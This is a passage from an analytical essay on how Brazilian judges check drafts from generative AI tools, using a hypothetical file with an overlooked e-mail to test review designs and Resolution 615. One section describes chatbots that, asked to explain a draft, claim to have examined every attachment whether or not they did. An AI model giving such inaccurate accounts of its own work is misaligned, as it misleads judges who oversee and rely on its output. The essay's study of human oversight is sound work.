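Judges cannot realistically inspect training data. Victor was trained on about three terabytes of data from 22,000 appeals filed between 2014 and 2017, and general LLMs are trained on far more data, which is often secret. Reading the training data would also not tell Marina's judge what is on page 143. A short description of the data can still be useful, because a clerk who knows that Victor was trained on appeals up to 2017 has a reason to look for legal issues that the court recognised later. Depieri and Meier found no public information on whether the court has updated the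 data since.

### Asking the model to explain itself

A judge who wants to know how the sources bear on the result may ask the tool. Suppose the judge asks why the draft dismisses Marina's claim, and the chatbot replies that it examined every attachment and found no acknowledgement of her notice.

Such models predict each word from the words before it, as Belli and colleagues explain. An ordinary chatbot has no separate record of how it produced a draft, so when asked, it generates new text that fits the question and the draft. Careful drafters usually report that they examined every attachment, so the model may well produce that sentence whether or not it is true. Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which may better show how they reached the answer. But those steps are also generated text, and they can leave out something that influenced the result.

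The explanation can still be useful as an argument. If the chatbot cites a screenshot of the company's records that shows no notice, the judge can open the screenshot and decide how much it proves without knowing what happened inside the model. But if the explanation mentions no other document, he cannot treat that as evidence that the file contains none.

Changing one input and running the tool again is a better way to find out what affected the draft. If the judge removes the screenshot and the draft still dismisses the claim, the result probably did not depend on it. If he points the tool to page 143 and the draft now favours Marina, the e-mail made the difference, but he can run the second test only if he already knows about the e-mail. LLMs may also give different answers to the same request, so he would need several runs to be confident. A judge with nine or more cases to close that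 day could not do this for each one, but a court could do it on a sample of files when it audits a tool.

### What Brazilian tools let users see and edit

The Supreme Federal Court launched MARIA, its first generative AI tool, in December 2024. According to Belli and colleagues, the court first used it to draft editable summaries of justices' votes in the court's existing format, summarise the facts in appeals, and prepare a first analysis of *reclamações*, a class of case in which the court has an established precedent. Depieri and Meier add that this analysis answers the questions court staff start with when they study a case.

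Some of these uses produce output that is much easier for a person to revise than others. A justice who wrote a vote knows what is in it and will probably notice a mistake in the summary. Someone who reads a summary of the facts in an unfamiliar appeal has nothing to compare it with, and so is unlikely to know what to change, even if the text is just as easy to edit.

The court's president said that staff would always analyse what MARIA produces, but Depieri and Meier found no clear guidelines on how to do so. They could find only news on the court's own website, which revealed very little about the technology or the procedure. An outsider therefore cannot judge whether a user can trace a sentence in a summary of facts to the page behind it. The court is better placed to examine the system because, as Belli and colleagues report, the developer had to hand over the source code and all rights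 to it. The code should let the court's engineers see how the system selects documents and what instructions it gives the model, but it will not show them why the model left out a particular e-mail.

By its own count, the regional labour court of Rio Grande do Sul used a tool called Galileu to draft 1,954 decisions in April 2025, or about 108 per working day. Depieri and Meier doubt that people will properly check all such drafts. They may be right, but the number alone does not show it. At 45 minutes each, checking them would take nearly 1,500 hours, roughly a month's full-time work for ten judges, which a regional court could spread over its judges and their staff. To find out whether it did, one would need to know how long they spent on each draft and what they opened while reading it.

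The CNJ has also made a generative assistant called APOIA available to every court. It writes reports and case summaries, reviews legal texts and looks for repetitive lawsuits. The question about MARIA's summaries also applies to APOIA's, but across far more courts.

The tool that outsiders can examine most easily, RAFA 2030, has little to do with deciding cases. It labels the Supreme Federal Court's lawsuits according to the United Nations' development goals. Its code is public, and its public website has technical explanations and live statistics. By contrast, Depieri and Meier found no figures on how many cases the court had decided with Victor's help, and lawyers cannot find out whether Victor assessed their cases.

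Tracing an output becomes harder with time. Depieri and Meier cite research finding that Brazilian courts had abandoned more than 65% of their recorded AI projects by the end of 2023. If Marina's appeal came up two years after the judgment, the tool that summarised her file might no longer exist. The appeal court could still read page 143, but it could learn how the tool missed that page only if somebody had kept the version, the instructions and the list of documents.

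### About 45 minutes a case

The CNJ's newest annual statistics, *Justiça em Números 2026*, show 45.2 million cases closed in 2025, according to Estado de Minas' *Judiciário tem 75,5 milhões de processos pendentes* (2026). Campos (2026), in *Morosidade é desafio para o Judiciário*, cites the same report's figure of 16,108 judges. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 2,806 closed cases per judge, more than the published average of 2,366. The two averages must be based on different counts of judges or cases, so the table below uses both.

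A judge who worked eight hours a day, 240 days a year, and did nothing but decide cases would have 115,200 minutes a year for them. The CNJ's averages for 2023 imply about 240 working days, since judges handled 2,063 cases each, according to Correio Braziliense's *Judiciário tem custo de R$ 132 bilhões* (2024), and 8.6 per working day, according to IstoÉ's *Juízes concluíram 8,6 ações por dia em 2023, indica CNJ* (2024). The assumption is generous because it allows little leave and no time for meetings.

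| What one counts | Per judge per year | Minutes for each |
|---|---|---|
| Cases resolved under the CNJ's main target, 2025 | 1,909 | 60 |
| Cases closed, published average for 2025 | 2,366 | 49 |
| Cases closed in 2025, divided by 16,108 judges | 2,806 | 41 |
| Judgments and other decisions, at Bahia's ratio | 6,005 | 19 |

The count of 30,757,195 resolved cases in the first row comes from CNJ's *Monitoramento da Estratégia Nacional do Poder Judiciário* (2026). It is lower than the number of closed cases because the two statistics measure different stages of a lawsuit.

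The last row accounts for the possibility that a judge may sign several decisions in one case. TJBA's *Resumo Estatistico Mensal Junho 2026* (2026), a statistical summary from Bahia's state court, lists 2,354,264 judgments and decisions and 1,100,173 closed cases, or 2.1 decisions per closed case. Bahia may not be typical, and many of these decisions are short.

A reasonable middle figure is 45 minutes per case, which has to cover all the work on it, including hearings. In the first half of 2026, Rio de Janeiro's state court made 1.564 million decisions and held about 121,000 hearings, about 48,000 of them for conciliation, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça do RJ julgou mais de 1 milhão de processos* (2026). If each of the other 73,000 or so hearings took an hour of a judge's time, they would average nearly three minutes per decision.

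The time per case has also fallen quickly. Sampi's *Judiciário bate recorde de despesas em 2024, e Barroso defende* (2025) reports that judges closed an average of 11 cases each per working day in 2024. In an eight-hour day, that left about 44 minutes per case, down from 56 in 2023.

Checking a draft against the file can easily take longer. At 15 seconds a page, Marina's judge would need 45 minutes to get through 180 pages, and at that speed he might recognise an e-mail without taking in what it proves. At a minute a page, he would need three hours. Measured times for this kind of work are hard to find, but the Supreme Federal Court estimated that an employee needs 44 minutes to classify five documents in a case, which Victor does in about four seconds. Classifying the documents would therefore use up nearly the whole budget. The court used this estimate to show how much time Victor saves,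 so it may be too high.

The 45 minutes is an average, and judges can spend less time on the many cases that involve no disputed facts. Correio Braziliense reports that tax collection made up 31% of pending cases in 2023, and that a single agreement between the CNJ, the federal courts and the government's lawyers ended 270,000 of them. If 60% of a judge's cases took 10 minutes each, the other 40% could have about 97 minutes each. That is enough time to skim a 180-page file and read the important parts properly, especially if a tool has already done most of the writing.

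So a judge with an average caseload could check the drafts that most need it, if somebody picks the right ones. Marina's case would be easy to miss, because only the e-mail distinguishes it from a routine consumer claim over a few months' fees.

### The work of staff

The budget so far leaves out the people who work alongside judges. The courts' workforce in 2023 was 446,534 people, including judges, staff, interns and contractors, according to Correio Braziliense. Barroso, then head of the CNJ, put the number of judges at 18,000 in 2025, which means about 24 other people for every judge. In Mato Grosso do Sul, the state court has 217 judges and 5,838 staff, or 27 for each judge, according to Correio do Estado's *Juízes de MS caem para 3º lugar no ranking nacional dos supersalários* (2026).

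Many of these people run registries, computers and buildings and never work on a draft. But if each judge had three assistants working only on cases, the working time available for a case would rise from 45 minutes to three hours, enough for one of them to read Marina's whole file at a minute a page. The judge would still depend on what the assistant passes on, though he could ask her what she read. If she produced the summary with the tool and did not open the file either, the extra time would not have been used to read it.

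In the highest courts, staff must do most of the checking. *Um balanço do 1º semestre no STF e STJ* (Freire, 2026) reports that the Superior Court of Justice, which has 33 justices, judged 291,280 cases in the first half of 2026. It gives the rate as 7.07 decisions per minute for each justice, but with a 40-hour week the correct figure is about seven minutes per decision. No justice can compare a draft with a file in that time, so a rule that requires "the judge" to review AI output must in practice mean the judge's office, at least in most of these cases.

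### A reason to open the file

The CNJ's main national target is for courts to judge more cases than they receive. In 2025 they resolved 102.9% of the number filed. Marina's judge adds one case to the number resolved whether he spends an hour finding the e-mail and rewriting the judgment or signs the draft in two minutes.

The target exists for a good reason. Pending cases had been open for an average of three years and seven months, according to CNJ figures published in Estado de Minas, and the people in them are waiting for a decision. Rio de Janeiro's state court set up its "sentence group" in 2009 partly to meet such targets. Último Segundo reports that about 60 judges now each take on some 60 cases a month that are ready for judgment elsewhere in the court, in addition to their normal duties. In a month of 20 working days, that means three extra cases a day. A judge who comes in at this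 stage may never have met the parties or followed the dispute, so she knows the case only from the file or somebody's summary of it.

Judges have other reasons to check, such as conscience, reputation and the prospect of an appeal. But an appeal is a weak incentive when the error is an omission that the losing party may not notice either. And a judge whose last fifty checks found nothing wrong will wonder whether to do the next one. Better tools produce longer runs of checks that find nothing, so a judge may have the least reason to check just when the tool makes one of its rare mistakes.

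### When review fails

Depieri and Meier describe a state judge in Maranhão who was investigated after his output suddenly jumped. He issued an average of 80 decisions a month from January to July 2024, then 969 in August. If he worked eight hours a day, 22 days a month, his average time per decision fell from more than two hours to 11 minutes. Nearly identical claims or extra help from staff could explain part of such a jump, but the investigators also found citations of nonexistent case law and generic decisions that did not address the details of each case. The CNJ opened the investigation in October 2024, and it was still open when Depieri and Meier wrote in 2025.

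The two US federal judges who withdrew rulings had a different problem. Their staff had used the chatbots, so several people could review the text, but each may have assumed that someone else had checked the sources. The outcome was fairly mild because the judges could correct their own rulings. In the Georgia divorce case, undoing an order that relied on fake precedents required an appeal.

A statement that somebody has reviewed the text does not prove much either. In March 2025, a judge in Brazil's Federal District warned the parties in a decision on the merits that a person had reviewed everything the AI generated, but that errors remained possible because the technology was at an early stage. Depieri and Meier think the judge was shifting responsibility to the tool, and the wording does sound like that. Still, the warning gave the parties a reason to compare the decision with the file,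 which most Brazilian judgments written with AI do not give. Nothing in the case shows that the review failed.

Without such a notice, a party has little evidence to work with. Early in 2025, a lawyer in São Paulo asked the state court to annul a decision because ChatGPT had estimated a "medium to large probability" that an AI had written some or all of it. The court rightly found this evidence insufficient. A chatbot's guess about who wrote a text is poor evidence, and even proof that an AI wrote the decision would not show that the judge had failed to check it. A log of what the judge opened before signing would have been far more useful to both sides.

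These cases cannot show how often review fails. They also give a distorted picture of which errors are common, because invented precedents are the easiest errors to find.

Suppose 10,000 judgments contain 20 invented precedents and 500 decisive omissions. If lawyers discover half of the invented precedents but only 1% of the omissions, the public hears of ten invented precedents and five omissions. Invented precedents then look twice as common as omissions, although omissions are 25 times as common. In real judgments, invented precedents could just as well be the more common error, and the public could not tell from the published cases.

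A court could get a much better estimate by drawing closed cases at random and having people read each file in full and compare it with the judgment. Reading 500 files at three hours each would take about 1,500 hours, roughly as long as checking Galileu's drafts for April 2025. If the readers found no decisive omission in any of the 500, the true rate would probably be below 0.6%. With 45.2 million cases closed a year, a rate of 0.6% would still mean about 270,000 cases with decisive omissions.

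## Design measures that have been tested

An audit of closed cases can show how often a court's tools leave out a decisive document, but it comes too late to help Marina. Researchers have also tested ways to help people catch a tool's errors before they decide. Software can ask for the person's own view first, display a warning, or link each statement to its source. Most of the experiments used laypeople and short, simplified cases, so they are a rough guide to what judges would do with a full file.

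### Deciding before seeing the output

Having people commit to a view before they see the tool's answer can reduce anchoring. They then start from their own view and will notice if the tool's answer conflicts with it.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this on 150 people in Spain. Each person read three simulated criminal cases with seven witness statements, all supporting the same conclusion, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw an assessment supposedly from an AI system, which the researchers had set in advance and made wrong in the third case.

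One group rated each case and then saw the AI's assessment, which they could confirm or change. The other group confirmed or changed the assessment first, then gave their own rating without the assessment on screen. The table shows how many people were right in the third case.

| | Own rating first (74 people) | AI's assessment first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own rating, AI off the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
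| Decision with the AI on the screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who had not yet seen the wrong assessment rated the case much more accurately, but they lost much of this advantage once they saw it. Of the 74 people who rated the case before seeing the assessment, 49 were right at first and only 32 afterwards. The remaining difference between them and the people who saw the assessment first could easily be chance.

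Only ten of the 74 adopted the AI's wrong answer. Since there were three possible ratings, the other 32 who got it wrong must have chosen "medium". Doubt of this kind would be enough for Marina to lose, because according to the draft she has to prove that the company received her notice.

In the second, larger experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries each judged nine cases, three of which came with a wrong AI assessment. The researchers removed the more ambiguous witness statements, so the right answer should have been obvious. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who rated the case before seeing the AI's assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, against 28 for those who had already seen the wrong assessment. But with the assessment on the screen, only 31.3% of the first group and 29.5% of the second got all three cases with a wrong assessment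 right.

Other experiments are more favourable. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. They were most accurate when they predicted both before and after seeing the algorithm's prediction. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, people also predicted first, and changed their prediction in only a minority of cases after seeing the computer's. They knew the computer was right 68% of the time, so keeping their first predictions may have been sensible caution or a failure to use good advice.

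Timing can also affect how people use correct advice. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2023) concluded from an experiment on detecting lies that timing is key to whether people adopt an algorithm's feedback. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw the AI's correct assessments before rating did better than those who rated first, but the second experiment showed no such difference.

None of this shows how judges would respond. Agudo and colleagues justified using laypeople by citing earlier work in which laypeople behaved much like professionals, but in the pathology experiment more experienced participants relied on the system less. Deciding first seems to improve the first judgment without reliably protecting the final one. A court would therefore benefit most if it recorded the first judgment and had someone review the cases in which the judge later changed it.

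Agudo and colleagues suggest something similar, in which a human auditor or committee examines disagreements between the person and the AI. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the judge and the tool disagreed in 34, which would be a lot of extra cases to review. Better tools would probably reduce that number. But reading the evidence first takes the most time. The participants had at most seven short statements to read in each case, whereas Marina's file has 180 pages.

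### Interrupting quick acceptance

Asking for a person's view first is a "cognitive forcing function", a step that interrupts quick acceptance of an answer. A program might also delay its output or show it only on request.

In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, described by Agudo and colleagues, people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and choose a similar dish with less. When the AI was wrong, people who answered before seeing its answer did better and followed its advice less often than those who saw its answer first, but no group avoided the errors completely. Results from simulated criminal cases three years later were less encouraging, and it is unclear whether the difference comes from the task, the interface or something else.

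Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, propose a design in which an algorithm gives advice only when it is likely to help the person decide. This could spare judges a lot of unnecessary advice. But it would not have helped much with Marina's claim, because a tool that missed the e-mail would have no information showing that a judge who also missed it needed help.

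Some systems put the extra step in the wrong place, by requiring it when officials disagree with the tool. In Catalonia, prison officials use the RisCanvi tool to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. According to Agudo and colleagues, an official who changes the tool's rating needs a second person to validate the change. Officials disagree with the tool in only 3.2% of cases, although fewer than two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

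The 3.2% figure does not prove deference, because there is no baseline to compare it with. But requiring a second signature only for changes makes it easier to accept a wrong rating than to correct it. To encourage checking, a court would need to require at least as much work from a judge who accepts a draft as from one who changes it.

### Warnings and the Loomis case

A warning is meant to make people give a tool's output the right weight, and it takes only a few seconds to read. The best-known legal example comes from Wisconsin, where prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, rated him as high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the tool, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's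 history, and imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score when the company kept its method secret. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Justice Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote that judges may consider such scores if the report containing them includes these warnings:

- the company has refused to disclose how the tool weighs the factors;
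- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.

The court also barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determinative factor in deciding whether that person can safely live in the community under supervision. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, likewise required "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record.

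This duty to explain is better designed than "follow or explain", because a judge has to justify a sentence whether or not it agrees with the score. But it is hard to enforce. The trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and nobody could check that. The duty would be even weaker for an LLM's draft, since the LLM can also write the reasons the judge is supposed to give independently.

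Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's warnings on 878 American laypeople with jury experience. The participants considered fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed how likely participants thought reoffending was and how confident they felt, but did not change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* summarises the results.

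Plainer language made essentially no difference, and neither did telling people how inaccurate the predictions were. When the researchers then combined strong graphic warnings with feedback and a reward for being right, people followed the advice less often, but they rejected it more when it was closer to the truth. The warnings made them more distrustful but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

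This is probably because a general warning contains no information about the case at hand. Reading that the tool sometimes leaves out documents gives Marina's judge no more reason to doubt the draft in her case than any other draft. A message that the tool could not read pages 140 to 180 would be much more useful. Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested general warnings, so their results are not evidence against specific ones.

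### Confidence figures and explanations

A tool can also display a certainty score with each answer. Unlike a general warning, this could direct a judge to the drafts that most need checking. But the scores have to be calibrated, so that about 90% of the drafts marked as 90% certain turn out to be right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few studies of risk tools report calibration, even though researchers can check a prediction of reoffending against what happened. Calibration would be harder to establish for draft judgments, because lawyers may disagree about which ones are right.

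In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a reading tool whose "AI Confidence" label shows whether passages in the source text support an answer. They state that the label is not the probability that the answer is correct. Every sentence in Marina's summary has support in the file, so the summary could get the highest rating from a label like this.

Explanations of an AI's output are meant to help people judge whether to trust it. Chen and colleagues note that in earlier research, people were found to be at risk of relying too much on AI recommendations even when these came with explanations. An explanation helps most when the error is in the reasoning it sets out. In Marina's case, the draft's reasoning is good but its facts are incomplete, and an explanation based on the same facts would probably look convincing too.

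### Links from statements to sources

JudgmentLens was designed to help people without legal training understand a finished judgment. It produces a summary, a timeline, a chart of the court's reasoning and a list of evidence. Clicking an icon beside a statement opens the judgment at the paragraph it is based on and highlights the relevant text, with the surrounding paragraphs visible. This is meant to make checking statements quick enough that people will do it.

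Sixteen Chinese readers without legal training each read one theft judgment with the tool and another as an ordinary PDF. Both judgments were 14 pages long, and the researchers varied which judgment and which format came first. After each judgment, the readers answered five questions about the outcome, the disputed issues, the evidence and what the parties had to do next.

| | PDF | JudgmentLens |
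|---|---|---|
| Average time | 14.7 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Score on the questions, out of 10 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| Readers' rating of their own understanding, out of 7 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Workload, out of 7 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

The readers saved about 29% of their time and felt they understood more. Their scores also rose, but by too little to rule out chance in such a small group. The gap between felt and measured understanding matters for courts because a judge who feels sure he has understood a file is less likely to open it.

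The experiment provides no evidence about over-reliance, because the researchers had checked the tool's statements beforehand and did not plant errors for readers to find. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they did not use readers' behaviour to measure epistemic agency, the ability to inspect and question an interpretation and control one's conclusions. They instead asked readers how much control they felt they had. Readers rated JudgmentLens highest for control, but the plain PDF highest for how well they could verify what they read.

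The same readers later used a PDF with the chatbot DeepSeek. One said they were checking "whether the AI's answer was true, not actively analyzing the case". Another did not know what to ask without already knowing which points mattered. These are only individual comments, but they describe a risk for judges. A judge who follows every link in a draft may spend half an hour confirming its statements without asking what else is in the file.

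### Opposing arguments and planted errors

Agudo and colleagues suggest reversing the usual roles, so that a person decides and the AI looks for errors. For example, a tool could write the best argument against the judge's decision. Their experiments did not test this design, but they show a danger in it. Some people who had first given a correct rating changed their minds after seeing a mistaken second opinion.

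If a judge gets 95 of 100 decisions right, a tool that argues against every decision will be wrong 95 times. If it persuades him to correct two of his five errors but also to change two right decisions, the court is no more accurate than before. A tool that only had to point to evidence would be safer, because the judge could open the document and see what it proved. If it pointed Marina's judge to page 143, he could check the page in a minute or two.

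A court could also plant errors to keep judges attentive even when their tool rarely makes mistakes. It would occasionally give a judge the file of a closed case with a draft that leaves out a decisive document, then tell the judge whether they caught the omission.

Agudo and colleagues planted errors to measure how people responded, so their results do not show whether planted errors would train judges' attention. The time required is easier to estimate. If one draft in fifty had a planted error, a judge with 2,366 cases a year would receive about 47 such drafts, and reviewing them at 45 minutes each would take about 35 hours. If he found 28 of the 47 errors, the court would know that he catches roughly 45% to 75% of such omissions. He might learn to recognise the test files, or resent them, especially if the court used the results to discipline him.

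### Finding page 143

Having the judge decide before he sees the software's draft would help Marina only if he read the file first. Suppose the software showed him the summary, asked for his provisional view and then displayed the draft. Relying on the summary, he would write that she had no proof, and the draft would match his view. The court could claim that he had formed his own view before seeing the draft, even though he had based it on the software's summary.

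Links from the summary to the file would not lead him to the e-mail, because the summary doesn't mention it. He might notice it by luck if a link took him to page 142 and he read on. Links could still help, because software could highlight claims that have no source. The draft's premise that nothing in the file proves receipt would be such a claim, since no single page can be its source.

The tool could also link in the other direction, from each document in the file to the statements that cite it. The judge would then have a list of the documents that the summary and draft never mention. If Marina's file contained 40 documents and the tool cited ten, he would have 30 titles to look through, and he would probably notice "E-mail from customer service". This would take a few minutes at most if the titles were informative, but he might pass over the e-mail if the tool had labelled it "Attachment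 17".

A court could measure such omissions by asking experienced judges to mark the important documents in a sample of case files, then counting how many of those documents the summaries mention. This would adapt a measure Williams mentions called recall, which lawyers use to check what share of the relevant documents their software finds when it searches a fixed set. Williams points out that recall does not work for a generated text, which is not a selection from a fixed set, but the documents in a case file are a fixed set.

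### Comparison with the Brazilian rule

Resolution 615 requires courts to let users review and correct an output, but it does not specify an interface. The table shows how far the resolution covers each measure, using Marina's case as the test.

| Measure | Could it reveal the e-mail? | Does Resolution 615 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge decides before seeing the draft | Yes, if he reads the file first | No, though one reading of the low-risk category for drafts favours it |
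| General warning to the judge | Probably not | No, only notices to outside users |
| Links from statements to sources | Only by luck | Not by name, but they are a good way to let users review the data |
| List of documents the output does not cite | Yes | Not expressly, though article 32 could support it |
| Search for opposing evidence | Yes, if it covers the attachments | No |
| Planted errors | Not directly | No, though audits of high-risk tools could include them |

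The rule therefore comes closest to requiring source links, which are most useful for catching invented or misquoted material. The measures that could reveal an omission are mostly optional. Article 19 requires judges to verify an LLM's output, but a judge could plausibly claim to have done so by following the links.

The right to review data "in detail" could be read as supporting a requirement that the tool list the documents it did not cite, since a judge can hardly review the data behind a summary without knowing what the tool left out. The CNJ's AI committee could recommend this reading to courts. The resolution also requires training for judges who use private chatbots, and a short exercise with a missing document would probably teach them more than another list of general risks.

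### The case against a mandatory interface

If the evidence favours some of these measures, the CNJ could require every court to adopt them. One objection is that this could delay cases. A compulsory two-minute pause before each judgment would take 79 hours a year from a judge with 2,366 cases, enough time to decide about 105 more at 45 minutes each. The people in those cases would wait longer, whether or not the judge used the pauses to think.

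Judges would also get used to these measures. A person who sees the same warning nine times a day will soon stop reading it, and judges who must enter a provisional view might start writing "dismiss" out of habit. Participants in the study by Agudo and colleagues judged at most nine cases each, about as many as a Brazilian judge closes in a day, so the study could not test whether any benefit would last for a month.

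Courts also need some freedom to organise their work, and article 99 of the Brazilian Constitution guarantees the judiciary administrative autonomy. A step that makes sense for a disputed consumer claim may waste time in a court that mostly closes uncontested tax cases. A detailed rule could also become outdated quickly if AI tools improve. The AI in Agudo and colleagues' experiments was wrong a third of the time. With a much better tool, each check would take just as long but prevent fewer errors.

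A measure can also have side effects in real courts that an experiment on laypeople with simulated cases could easily miss. In an earlier version of the Kentucky study, Albright (2023) found that recommending lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because judges differed in how closely they followed the recommendations.

Williams objects more broadly that legal institutions without evidence about a tool tend to rely instead on procedures such as training, checklists and review duties. In New York, for example, approval of an AI tool for the courts means that it is technologically safe to use, but not that it suits any particular task. A mandatory interface could become another such procedure. A court could show that every judge had clicked through the required screens but not know whether the judges had caught any omissions.

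These objections are convincing against compulsory pauses, repeated warnings and a fixed order of work, but much weaker against requiring a tool to display certain information. A list of the documents the tool did not cite would mostly add work for the developer, and a judge with a simple case could ignore it. The CNJ could require that list and let courts choose the rest of the interface, as long as they tested the interface on closed case files with known omissions.

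A small court could not easily run such a test alone, but the CNJ could do it for APOIA, the assistant it offers to every court. The test could have 200 volunteer judges each check one file, half with the list and half without. A rise from 40% to 60% in the share who found the missing document would be large enough to distinguish from chance.
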